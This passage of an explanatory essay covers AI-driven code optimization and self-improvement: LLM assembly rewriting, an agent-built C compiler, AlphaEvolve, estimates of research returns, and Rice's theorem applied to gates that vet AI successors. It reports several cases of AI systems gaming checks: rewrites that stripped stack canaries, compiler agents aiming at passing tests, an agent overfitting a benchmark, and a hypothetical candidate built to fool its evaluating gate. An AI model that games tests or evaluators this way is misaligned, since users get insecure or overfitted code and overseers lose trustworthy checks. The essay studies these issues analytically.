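Some language models skip the compiler's rules and rewrite the assembly code it produces. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compiled 8,072 programs from programming competitions with GCC at -O3, a high optimization setting. The resulting assembly averaged 130 lines and included loops, which earlier superoptimizers such as STOKE could not restructure.

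They trained a small language model on 7,872 of these programs, scoring each attempt by its speedup, or zero if it failed any test. On the 200 remaining programs, 95.0 percent of the model's versions passed all their tests, up from 61.4 percent before training. The average speedup over GCC rose from 1.10 to 1.46, counting any version that failed or ran slower as 1.00. Keeping the best of eight attempts at each program raised the average to 1.93, about a third higher than with one attempt.

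GCC's optimization had already made these programs 2.65 times as fast, so a further factor of 1.46 is a lot. Part of the gain may come from GCC's conservative defaults. In one example, a program used a loop to count the 1s in a binary number, and Claude Opus 4 replaced the loop with a single instruction. Some old 64-bit processors lack that instruction, so GCC doesn't use it unless the programmer specifies that it is available.

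The trained model also depended on GCC. Given only the C source code, it produced nothing that would assemble into a program.

Wei and colleagues measured correctness with an average of nine tests per program. These tests ran 96.2 percent of the lines in the original programs, but a line that works for the tested numbers can still fail for others. For instance, a right shift gives the same result as division by 2 for 10 and −8, but the wrong result for −7. If a mistake affected one input in a million, nine random tests would miss it more than 99.99 percent of the time.

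A proof would cover every input, but the proof tools available for assembly code could not handle programs this complicated. A system that falls back on GCC's version whenever a test fails can therefore still use incorrect code if its tests miss the error. AI may help to supply the missing proofs, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 software libraries.

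A quarter of Claude Opus 4's successful rewrites removed stack canaries, which are values the compiler places next to a function's data in memory. If an attacker overflows the data, the canary changes and the program stops. The tests contained no attacks, so removing the canaries looked like an improvement. A proof that the original and rewritten versions give the same results might also have missed the problem, unless someone had included the protection in the specification.

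### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how AI agents wrote an entire compiler. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same code without internet access. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

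Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests that the agents used to find what to fix. When the agents reached Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's repairs. He solved this by having GCC compile most of Linux and the new compiler compile a random selection of files. If the result failed to run, the new compiler had miscompiled at least one of those files, and each agent could look for a different bug. The agents could work alone because they already had a trusted compiler to compare theirs with.

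GCC also compiled the code for the first stage of starting an ordinary PC, because the new compiler's version was too big to fit. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's tools to turn the new compiler's assembly code into a finished program. Even with every optimization turned on, the new compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with optimization turned off.

Outside tests of Claude's C compiler give a more mixed picture. In Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, one program compiled with it ran 12 percent faster than GCC's unoptimized build but 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimized build. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, reports an average performance loss of more than 70 percent across eight standard programs.

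The largest slowdown was reported in *CCC vs GCC* (2026), which tested the database program SQLite. A benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimized GCC took over two hours with CCC, or 737 times as long. A single query accounts for about 98 percent of that time, and the other 41 operations together took roughly 12 times as long as with GCC. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slowdown to the way CCC's compiled code moves values in and out of memory, which made each step about four times slower. That cannot explain why the one query ran 158,000 times slower. SQLite was probably doing far more work than necessary, perhaps because of an undetected fault in the compiled code.

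The same test found that the compiler's optimization settings did not change its output. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, also found an optimization that did nothing, although the source code contained a pass for it. Tests of correctness would not catch a pass that does nothing. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, thought the compiler resembled the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner saw several signs that the agents had aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem.

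The agents could not improve the compiler indefinitely. Carlini tried hard to fix its remaining faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked, and he concluded that it had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities". EURISKO's creations had also become harder to change as they grew. The limit Carlini found was specific to that model, however. He had given earlier models the same task, and each generation got further.

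The project was not an example of self-improvement. The compiler translates C but is written in Rust, so it cannot compile itself, and improving it would not have made Claude better at writing compilers.

### Later compilers and optimizing agents

The programmer Luis Lavena is using agents to build a compiler that will compile itself. *Jasper rough cut* (Lavena, 2026) describes September's progress on a new language called Jasper. The present compiler is written in another language, Crystal, and Lavena decided what Jasper needs next by counting the features its source code uses. The month's work cost $1,398 and took about two hours of Lavena's time a day. Once the compiler is rewritten in Jasper, it will reach a fixed point like any other self-compiling compiler.

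Better language models have also made agents better at speeding up ordinary programs. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) repeatedly asked agents to make code faster and measured the results. The code became 2 to 20 times as fast, depending on the task, and the gains grew with each new generation of models. As with Magellan, the extra progress came from newer models that someone else had trained.

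*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) used more than a thousand agents at once to run such a search. The agents wrote kernels, the short programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics processors. The system keeps every correct kernel in an archive, and a language model chooses which one to develop next or proposes a new design. On 209 problems, its kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions. Dumoulin found that adding agents stopped helping when the system could not measure their kernels reliably and quickly enough. One fix to the measuring process let the system evaluate 3.6 times as many kernels.

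A search also needs to measure the right thing. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes letting an agent spend a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns. The agent tailored the program so closely to one benchmark that the program did badly elsewhere. It made more general improvements only after Luu warned it of a second benchmark it could not see. Similarly, one of EURISKO's heuristics had exploited a weak measure by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

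Several groups therefore combine language models with conventional compilers. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 studies and calls this the most promising approach. It lists the main difficulties as ensuring correctness and handling large programs. One such system, described in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026), made programs up to 1.25 times as fast.

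Maxwell, which the company doubleAI launched in October 2026, rewrites programs while they run. According to doubleAI's *Maxwell*, the system proves each change equivalent to the original code before making it. In one of the company's demonstrations, a network analysis took 17.5 seconds instead of 61.4. These examples come from the vendor and may not be typical, but they suggest that requiring proof no longer limits an optimizer to a handful of instructions.

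*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can replace the optimizing part of Triton, a compiler for graphics processors. The developers of TVM, another compiler for AI models, expect to keep theirs, arguing that a compiler gives agents shared tools that each one would otherwise have to reinvent (quoted in Barber, 2026, *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*).

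### New algorithms for old problems

A program can also get faster by switching to a different algorithm. A compiler requires the new algorithm to give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the two may have little else in common. Compilers rarely make such changes because proving that two algorithms always agree can take new mathematics. In October and November 2026, AI systems produced several new mathematical results of this kind.

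One of them solves 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers had long assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it.

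The new method is faster by a factor of n²/n^1.9992, or n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is a gain of about 1.7 percent. The new method does not become twice as fast until the list has about 2^1250 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These figures also ignore constant factors. If each step of the new method took 2 percent longer than a step of the old one, the new method would be slower at a billion numbers. The result matters to theorists because they had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

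The Fourier transform offers a larger gain. It calculates how much of each frequency a series of measurements, such as a sound recording, contains. Doing this directly takes about n² steps for n measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which became famous in 1965, takes about n log n, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with very slightly fewer steps (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In November it reduced the number to about n times the square root of log n, an improvement on the fast Fourier transform by a factor of the square root of log n (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*).

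| Size of input (n) | Gain for 3SUM | Gain for the Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.006 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 1.011 | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.017 | 5.5 |

Constant factors matter here too. If each step of the new Fourier method took five times as long, the method would be slower at a million points and faster only above about 33 million. If each step took ten times as long, the method would need more than 10³⁰ points to be faster.

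For a million points, replacing direct calculation with the fast Fourier transform saved a factor of about 50,000, and the new method saves at most another factor of about 4.5. OpenAI also proved that no method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed constants, as the fast Fourier transform does, can improve on n times the square root of log n by more than a constant factor. A better AI could still find a smaller constant factor or a method that works in some other way.

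## From faster code to faster AI research

Most of these gains were in other people's programs. They count as self-improvement only if some of them benefit the AI that found them, which has happened at least once. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind Magellan, uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to code, and in 2025 it sped up part of the program that trains Gemini.

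### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Training a language model involves multiplying large matrices. The kernel that does this works in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule. They collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half to the search and kept the other half to test the result. As with Magellan's inlining rules, a bad rule could make the program slow but not incorrect.

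The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The second number is so much smaller because of Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. If the kernel takes a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the new training time as a fraction of the old one is

1 − p + p/s.

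With a new time of 0.99 and s = 1.23, p is about 0.053. So the kernel took roughly 5 percent of the training time, and even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved only that much. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving was nearly a fifth of this maximum.

A 1 percent saving is also small compared with the usual pace of AI research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given level of ability each year by a best guess of tenfold, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a 1 percent saving equals about a day and a half of progress, and about 230 such savings would equal a full year.

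The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days, where engineers had needed several months. Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) gives the engineers' time as weeks, but either way they could work on something else.

### Cheaper models and better models

A faster kernel makes a model cheaper to train but no more capable, so the model would find the same improvements as before, much as a recompiled compiler makes the same choices more quickly. But a more capable model may find improvements that the old one missed, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Magellan's inlining rule.

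Novikov and colleagues suggest one way to get from the first kind of gain to the second. Google could train the next Gemini to produce directly the kind of result that the current one reaches only through AlphaEvolve's long search, which would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. In 2025, they described the gains up to then as moderate and said each cycle of improvement took months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the same distinction into an economic model. In the model, research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology both lets each chip do more AI research work and reduces the share of tasks that need people. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for a shortage of work on another.

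Suppose that 20 percent of the work needs people and that every task has to be finished. By Amdahl's law, making the AI's part more efficient can speed up the whole by at most a factor of 5. A more capable model that halves the human share raises that limit to 10. Efficiency gains therefore have diminishing returns unless capability gains keep raising the limit.

### What r measures

Even if AI could do every task, improvements might get harder to find. Economists describe this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, r is 2.

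Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives r from a standard growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of the software and E the research effort at a given moment. Then

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ,

where θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

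Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. The growth rate falls if r is below 1 and stays the same if r is exactly 1.

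The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year and twice as many researchers get twice as much done (λ = 1). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 192 |
| 0.83 | 13.8 | 21.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| 1.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An r below 1 is less restrictive than a feedback factor k below 1, because software keeps doubling for ever, though more and more slowly, instead of levelling off. Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips are at the opposite extreme, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. In this model, that happens only when β is 0, which means improvements never get harder to find.

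### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change by playing many games and record how much stronger the accepted changes make it. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them, and measured research effort by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

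For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing on the subject. The central estimates of r were all above 1, but each rested on what amounts to a single data point. Estimates of r for the whole US economy are about 0.25 to 0.32, so research on software seems to have unusually high returns.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. They distrust the method because counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as image recognition.

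They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and computing at 1.3. Weighting computing at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives a growth rate of 1.15 for research effort. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, tripling each year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

That result depends heavily on how fast software improves. With the newer guess of tenfold a year, the same calculation gives 2.0. Given this much uncertainty, r could be above or below the threshold. The second measure also leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on.

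| Software | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Image recognition, game-like learning tasks, language models | published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Language models, threefold progress a year | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 |
| Language models, tenfold progress a year | OpenAI's staff and computing | 2.0 |

Even if r is above 1, progress speeds up only while software can still be made more efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI can do all AI research, software could still become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching its limits. It repeatedly draws random values for this and the model's other parameters to estimate the range of outcomes. Forethought calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence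 in the specific numbers. Its range for the remaining efficiency gains is not based on measurement, unlike the factor of 2.4 left in Leiserson and colleagues' matrix program.

### Experiments need computers

All these values of r rest on the assumption that more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing. But researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a training method requires training a model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that progress accelerates only if researchers can substitute for computing easily enough and AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

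Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case where extra researchers always help, but less and less. If computing accounts for two thirds of research output, eight times as many researchers with the same computers get only twice as much done, and a thousand times as many get ten times as much done. The value to compare with 1 is then a third of r. Their r values of 1.2 and 1.9 become 0.4 and 0.63, and even the 2.0 from tenfold yearly progress becomes 0.67. The limit is tighter still if experiments are strictly necessary, because progress can then grow no faster than the computing available for them, whatever r is.

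Nobody knows which case applies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say the limited evidence rules out an acceleration from software alone if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill propose answering the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

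Growth in computing may also have contributed to past progress by increasing the advantage of better model designs. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared an older type of language model with the transformer, the design that current models use. With 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations for training, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times as many operations, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of over 20,000, although the experiments stopped about five powers of ten short of that scale.

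If this is typical, much of the apparently steady stream of discoveries comes from a few discoveries whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would not get that added benefit, and estimates of r that credit it to researchers are too high. The argument is weaker for gains from better training data, which Epoch AI also considers a large part of recent progress.

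### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat high too.

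Amdahl's law also applies to people's work. If writing code took half of an engineer's day and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic found that reviewing code had become a bottleneck, because Claude wrote it faster than people could read it.

In a test similar to AlphaEvolve's task, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic cautions against reading this as a 52-fold speedup for real training. But the task stayed the same, and newer models did better on it, as with Magellan.

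Claude did less well at deciding what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and had various models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better about 20 percent of the time.

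The human share of the work has since kept shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the proportion of research and development work AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

A smaller experiment is easier to follow from start to finish. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model by itself:

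1. The agent edits the training code.
2. It trains the model for up to five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.
4. If the result is better than before, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by 11 percent. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, that time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

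Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, so the agent found improvements that he had missed. They also worked on a model twice as deep, which is some evidence that small experiments can predict the results of larger ones, at least when the difference in size is this small. But about 97 percent of the attempts produced no improvement, and the agent was not improving itself. It ran on a far more capable language model than the one it was training, and a faster way to match GPT-2 does not improve the agent.

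### How strong the whole loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. A link's strength is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve's kernel is a weak link because making it 1 percent faster speeds up training by only about 0.05 percent. Even if every other link passed gains on in full, a 1 percent gain would lead to only about another 0.05 percent after one trip around the loop.

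In the main loop, better algorithms lead to more capable models, which lead to the discovery of better algorithms. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, and this effect is usually negative because the easy discoveries have already been made. Progress speeds up by itself if the strength of the loop plus this direct effect is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this roughly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. They calculate that to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 15 percent compounds to a factor of 4 and 9 percent to a factor of 2.4. So AI is already speeding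 up AI research, but not by enough to meet that threshold. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the gain per point has been rising lately.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects the loop to stay below that threshold for at least a few years. He accepts that models now help build their successors, but he thinks friction takes away part of the gain at each turn, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

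His first reason is that agents do best with a single number to improve, as in autoresearch, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model can score better on a test and still be less useful to its users. During his doctorate, researchers in a field called AutoML promised to automate the design of AI models, but their work never changed his job. AlphaEvolve is also limited to problems where a program can score each attempt. Compiler passes suit automation because they are easy to score, so they are a poor guide to the rest of AI research.

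Lambert also doubts that adding more agents will keep helping for long. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to produce similar ideas. People will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, though he considers this a minor source of friction.

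Those who expect acceleration answer that past progress faced the same friction. Chan and colleagues note that the historical estimates of r already include diminishing returns and duplicated work. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI took over the research, and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. In response to Lambert's second point, they argue that progress would surely slow a great deal with a tenth as many researchers, so a large increase should speed it up.

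This reply counters the general claim that parallel research is wasteful, but not Lambert's point about similar models. The historical figures come from research by people with different training and hunches. If a million copies of one model duplicate more work than a million people would, λ falls, which lowers r. The reversed example also adds little support, because losing most of a small research staff could slow research far more than adding the millionth agent would speed it up.

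On judgement, Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from sudden inspiration, and that Claude is already good at this. Research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Anthropic also argues that even if models lack it, each person can steer much more work than before. That supports a large one-time speedup, but the speedup can keep growing only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking, because a fixed share caps the total.

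## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it allows

If people do less of the work of AI research, programs will have to do more of the checking, including checking new AI systems. Rice's theorem limits how reliable such checking programs can be, but the limit is narrower than it first sounds.

### The theorem and its proof

Two programs are equivalent if, on every input, they either give the same answer or both run forever. A property of programs is semantic if every program equivalent to one that has the property also has it. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and some don't. Rice's theorem states that for any nontrivial semantic property, there is no algorithm that, given the text of any program, always finishes and correctly determines whether the program has the property.

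"Never gives an odd answer" is a nontrivial semantic property. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not semantic, because anyone can pad a program with useless lines without changing its answers. "Stops within 1,000 steps on the input 0" isn't semantic either, since a fast program and a slow one can give the same answers. An algorithm can decide this last property by running the program on 0 for 1,000 steps.

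The proof shows that an algorithm R for any such property would solve the halting problem. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that LOOP lacks the property. (If LOOP has it, use the opposite property, which R can decide just as well by swapping its answers.) Some other program, G, has the property. Now take any program M that needs no input:

1. Write a program T that first runs M and ignores the result, then treats its own input exactly as G would.
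2. If M halts, T is equivalent to G, so T has the property.
3. If M runs forever, T never reaches its second part. It is then equivalent to LOOP and lacks the property.
4. Give the text of T to R. The answer shows whether M halts.

Writing T takes only a few lines, and nobody has to run it. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, R cannot exist.

Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for the sets of numbers that programs can list. He concluded that no general method can extract any information about such a set from the program that lists it, then added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

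Rice also showed that it does not help to consider only programs that always finish. Take any program M, and let Q be a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. Q always finishes, but it outputs an odd number for some n exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide for every Q whether it ever does so. Melo and colleagues propose building AI from finite machines that always halt. Halting alone doesn't make such properties decidable, so their proposal has to rely mainly on the machines' finite size.

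### What the theorem leaves open

As with the halting problem, we can still check particular programs. For any finite list of programs, there is even an algorithm that always gives the right answer by looking it up in a table. Someone has to work out the answers in the table, but the theorem doesn't rule that out.

A verifier that takes any program as input must sometimes approve a bad one, reject a good one or fail to finish. A sound verifier, meaning one that never approves a bad program, must reject some good programs if it always finishes. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound. A useful verifier is sound and still approves most of the programs people want to build.

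Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, is more pessimistic. He argues that general intelligence is a nontrivial semantic property, so no procedure can certify it soundly and completely, and an AI cannot do so for itself. He calls self-improvement plans that depend on such self-certification "ill-posed". That is true of plans that must judge every possible system correctly. His argument, like Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, does not apply to a designer who needs only one good candidate.

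### How compilers live with undecidability

Many compilers contain a sound verifier, the type checker, which makes sure before a program runs that it will never do something like add a number to a word. Suppose a function takes a whole number n and returns 5 if n × (n + 1) is even and the word "five" if it is odd. The program then adds 1 to the result. One of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the function always returns 5 and the addition always works. A typical type checker still rejects the program, because it looks at what each branch could return without working out which branch will run, which also lets it finish quickly.

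The programmer only has to delete the useless branch to make the rejected program acceptable. Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must handle any program, but a programmer who knows a checker's rules can write programs that fit them.

Other properties need proofs that a quick checker could not find by itself. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), gives the job of finding the proof to whoever wrote the program. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had applied the idea to operating systems, which may need to run code from strangers in their most sensitive part. It works as follows:

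1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The author compiles the program and proves that it follows the policy. Each loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round of the loop.
3. The recipient derives a logical formula from the machine code and the invariants. If the formula is true, the program follows the policy.
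4. A small program checks that the author's proof really proves this formula. If it does, the code can run at full speed with no further checks.

Necula's main example is a hand-optimized routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant is that one of the processor's storage slots holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. This implies that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read and, if it finishes, returns a whole number. That number might still be the wrong total, because the policy doesn't require the total to be correct.

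Finding a proof can take any amount of time, and no algorithm succeeds in every case, but checking a finished proof is mechanical and quick. The recipient therefore avoids the undecidable problem and has to trust only the policy and the small checker, so the program's author could be an AI that nobody trusts. If someone alters the code or the proof on the way, the two will usually no longer match. If they still match, the altered program is also safe.

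Most compilers have no such proof. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes proving all of LLVM correct as impractical. According to Lopes and Regehr in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, developers can either write a new compiler designed for proof, such as CompCert, or keep the old one and settle for a weaker check.

Translation validation is a check of this weaker kind. It examines each piece of code the compiler produces rather than the compiler itself. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues chose it because automatic proofs about the source code of LLVM's memory optimizations were not feasible.

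The tool Alive2 compares a function in LLVM's intermediate code before and after optimization. According to Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1*, it either proves that the new version is acceptable or produces inputs that show it isn't. Everything the new version can do must be something the old one could also have done, but the two don't have to be equivalent. For example, if a program reads a variable x before storing anything in it, LLVM allows x to have a different value at each read. Then x + x can be odd, while 2x is always even. So the compiler may replace x + x with 2x, which removes some possible results, but may not replace 2x with x + x, which adds some.

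No algorithm can make this comparison for every pair of programs, so Alive2 follows loops for only a fixed number of iterations and limits the time and memory for each check. If the limit is eight iterations and an optimization first goes wrong in the tenth, Alive2 will miss the bug. Lopes and colleagues designed it to avoid false alarms, whereas a type checker rejects some correct programs to avoid missing errors. An alarm from Alive2 should mean a real bug, but a pass does not guarantee that the optimization is correct.

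On LLVM's own test programs, Alive2 found 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by 2021. Some were ordinary mistakes. Others arose because LLVM's documentation was vague about how an instruction that picks one of two values should behave when an input is undefined in a certain way. Different parts of LLVM used different interpretations, out of at least five possible ones, so two passes that were each correct under its own interpretation could together break a program. The Alive2 team had to get LLVM's developers to agree on one meaning before anyone could say which pass was wrong.

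With translation validation, the validator can stay the same while the compiler keeps changing. An AI could rewrite one of LLVM's passes every night without anyone having to write a new proof about that pass.

### A candidate that reacts to the verdict

Compiled code doesn't behave differently depending on whether Alive2 approves it, but an AI might propose a successor that does. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate, a program that receives the current system p and a candidate q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. A sound gate accepts only candidates that score higher than p, and a complete gate accepts every such candidate.

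Let p be a program that answers 0. The candidate q works like this:

1. q runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, q answers 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, q answers 1.

If the gate accepts q, q is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, q is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Like the program P in Strachey's proof, q has to contain a copy of its own text, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists.

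Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem, since being better than a fixed program p is a nontrivial semantic property of q. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that causes the problem. This candidate resembles an AI that has learned what its evaluators reward and behaves accordingly.

This does little harm to a sound gate, which rejects q and so misses one improvement. Anyone who knows that the gate is sound can work out that it must reject q, and therefore that q is good, and can add a special rule to accept it. The new gate then fails on another candidate, so the gate can be improved endlessly, as a compiler can under the full employment theorem for compiler writers. The endless improvements to the gate are about as useful as those to the compiler.

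Since one good successor is enough, Moser and colleagues also consider a searcher, which receives p and the code of a generator, a program that proposes candidates. The searcher must return an improvement if the generator ever proposes one, and must never return anything else. Suppose the generator first proposes a candidate q and then proposes p over and over. The candidate q runs the searcher on p and the generator's code, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher returns q, it has returned a program no better than p. If it returns p or nothing, q is an improvement that it failed to return.

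So no searcher works with every possible generator, even if it can read the generator's code. Real designers are in a better position because they also choose the generator.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and gives the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds for every p and q. Since it always finishes, there is a limit to how many coins it can flip for each pair. If the limit is 20, there are about a million possible sequences of flips. A deterministic program could try all of them and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. That program would then be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

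Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an AI to construct q on purpose, but this protection weakens over time because every acceptance or rejection reveals something about how the gate works. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, since such a gate is not fully automatic, but this is not evidence that people would judge better.

### Fixed limits and what they miss

These impossibility results require programs that can run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantee holds again if the designer sets limits in advance. The searcher considers at most B proposals, gives up on any that takes too long to generate, and runs each of the others for at most T steps. A program scores 1 only if it answers 1 within T steps. Because the searcher can try everything, it always finishes, returns only programs that are improvements by this score, and finds one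 if the list of proposals contains any.

The trick with q no longer works. To compute its answer, q has to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps because it runs each candidate for up to T steps. So q runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can grow from round to round as long as the searcher can calculate them beforehand.

The searcher's guarantee is only about the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens every time. For ten tasks, it goes as follows:

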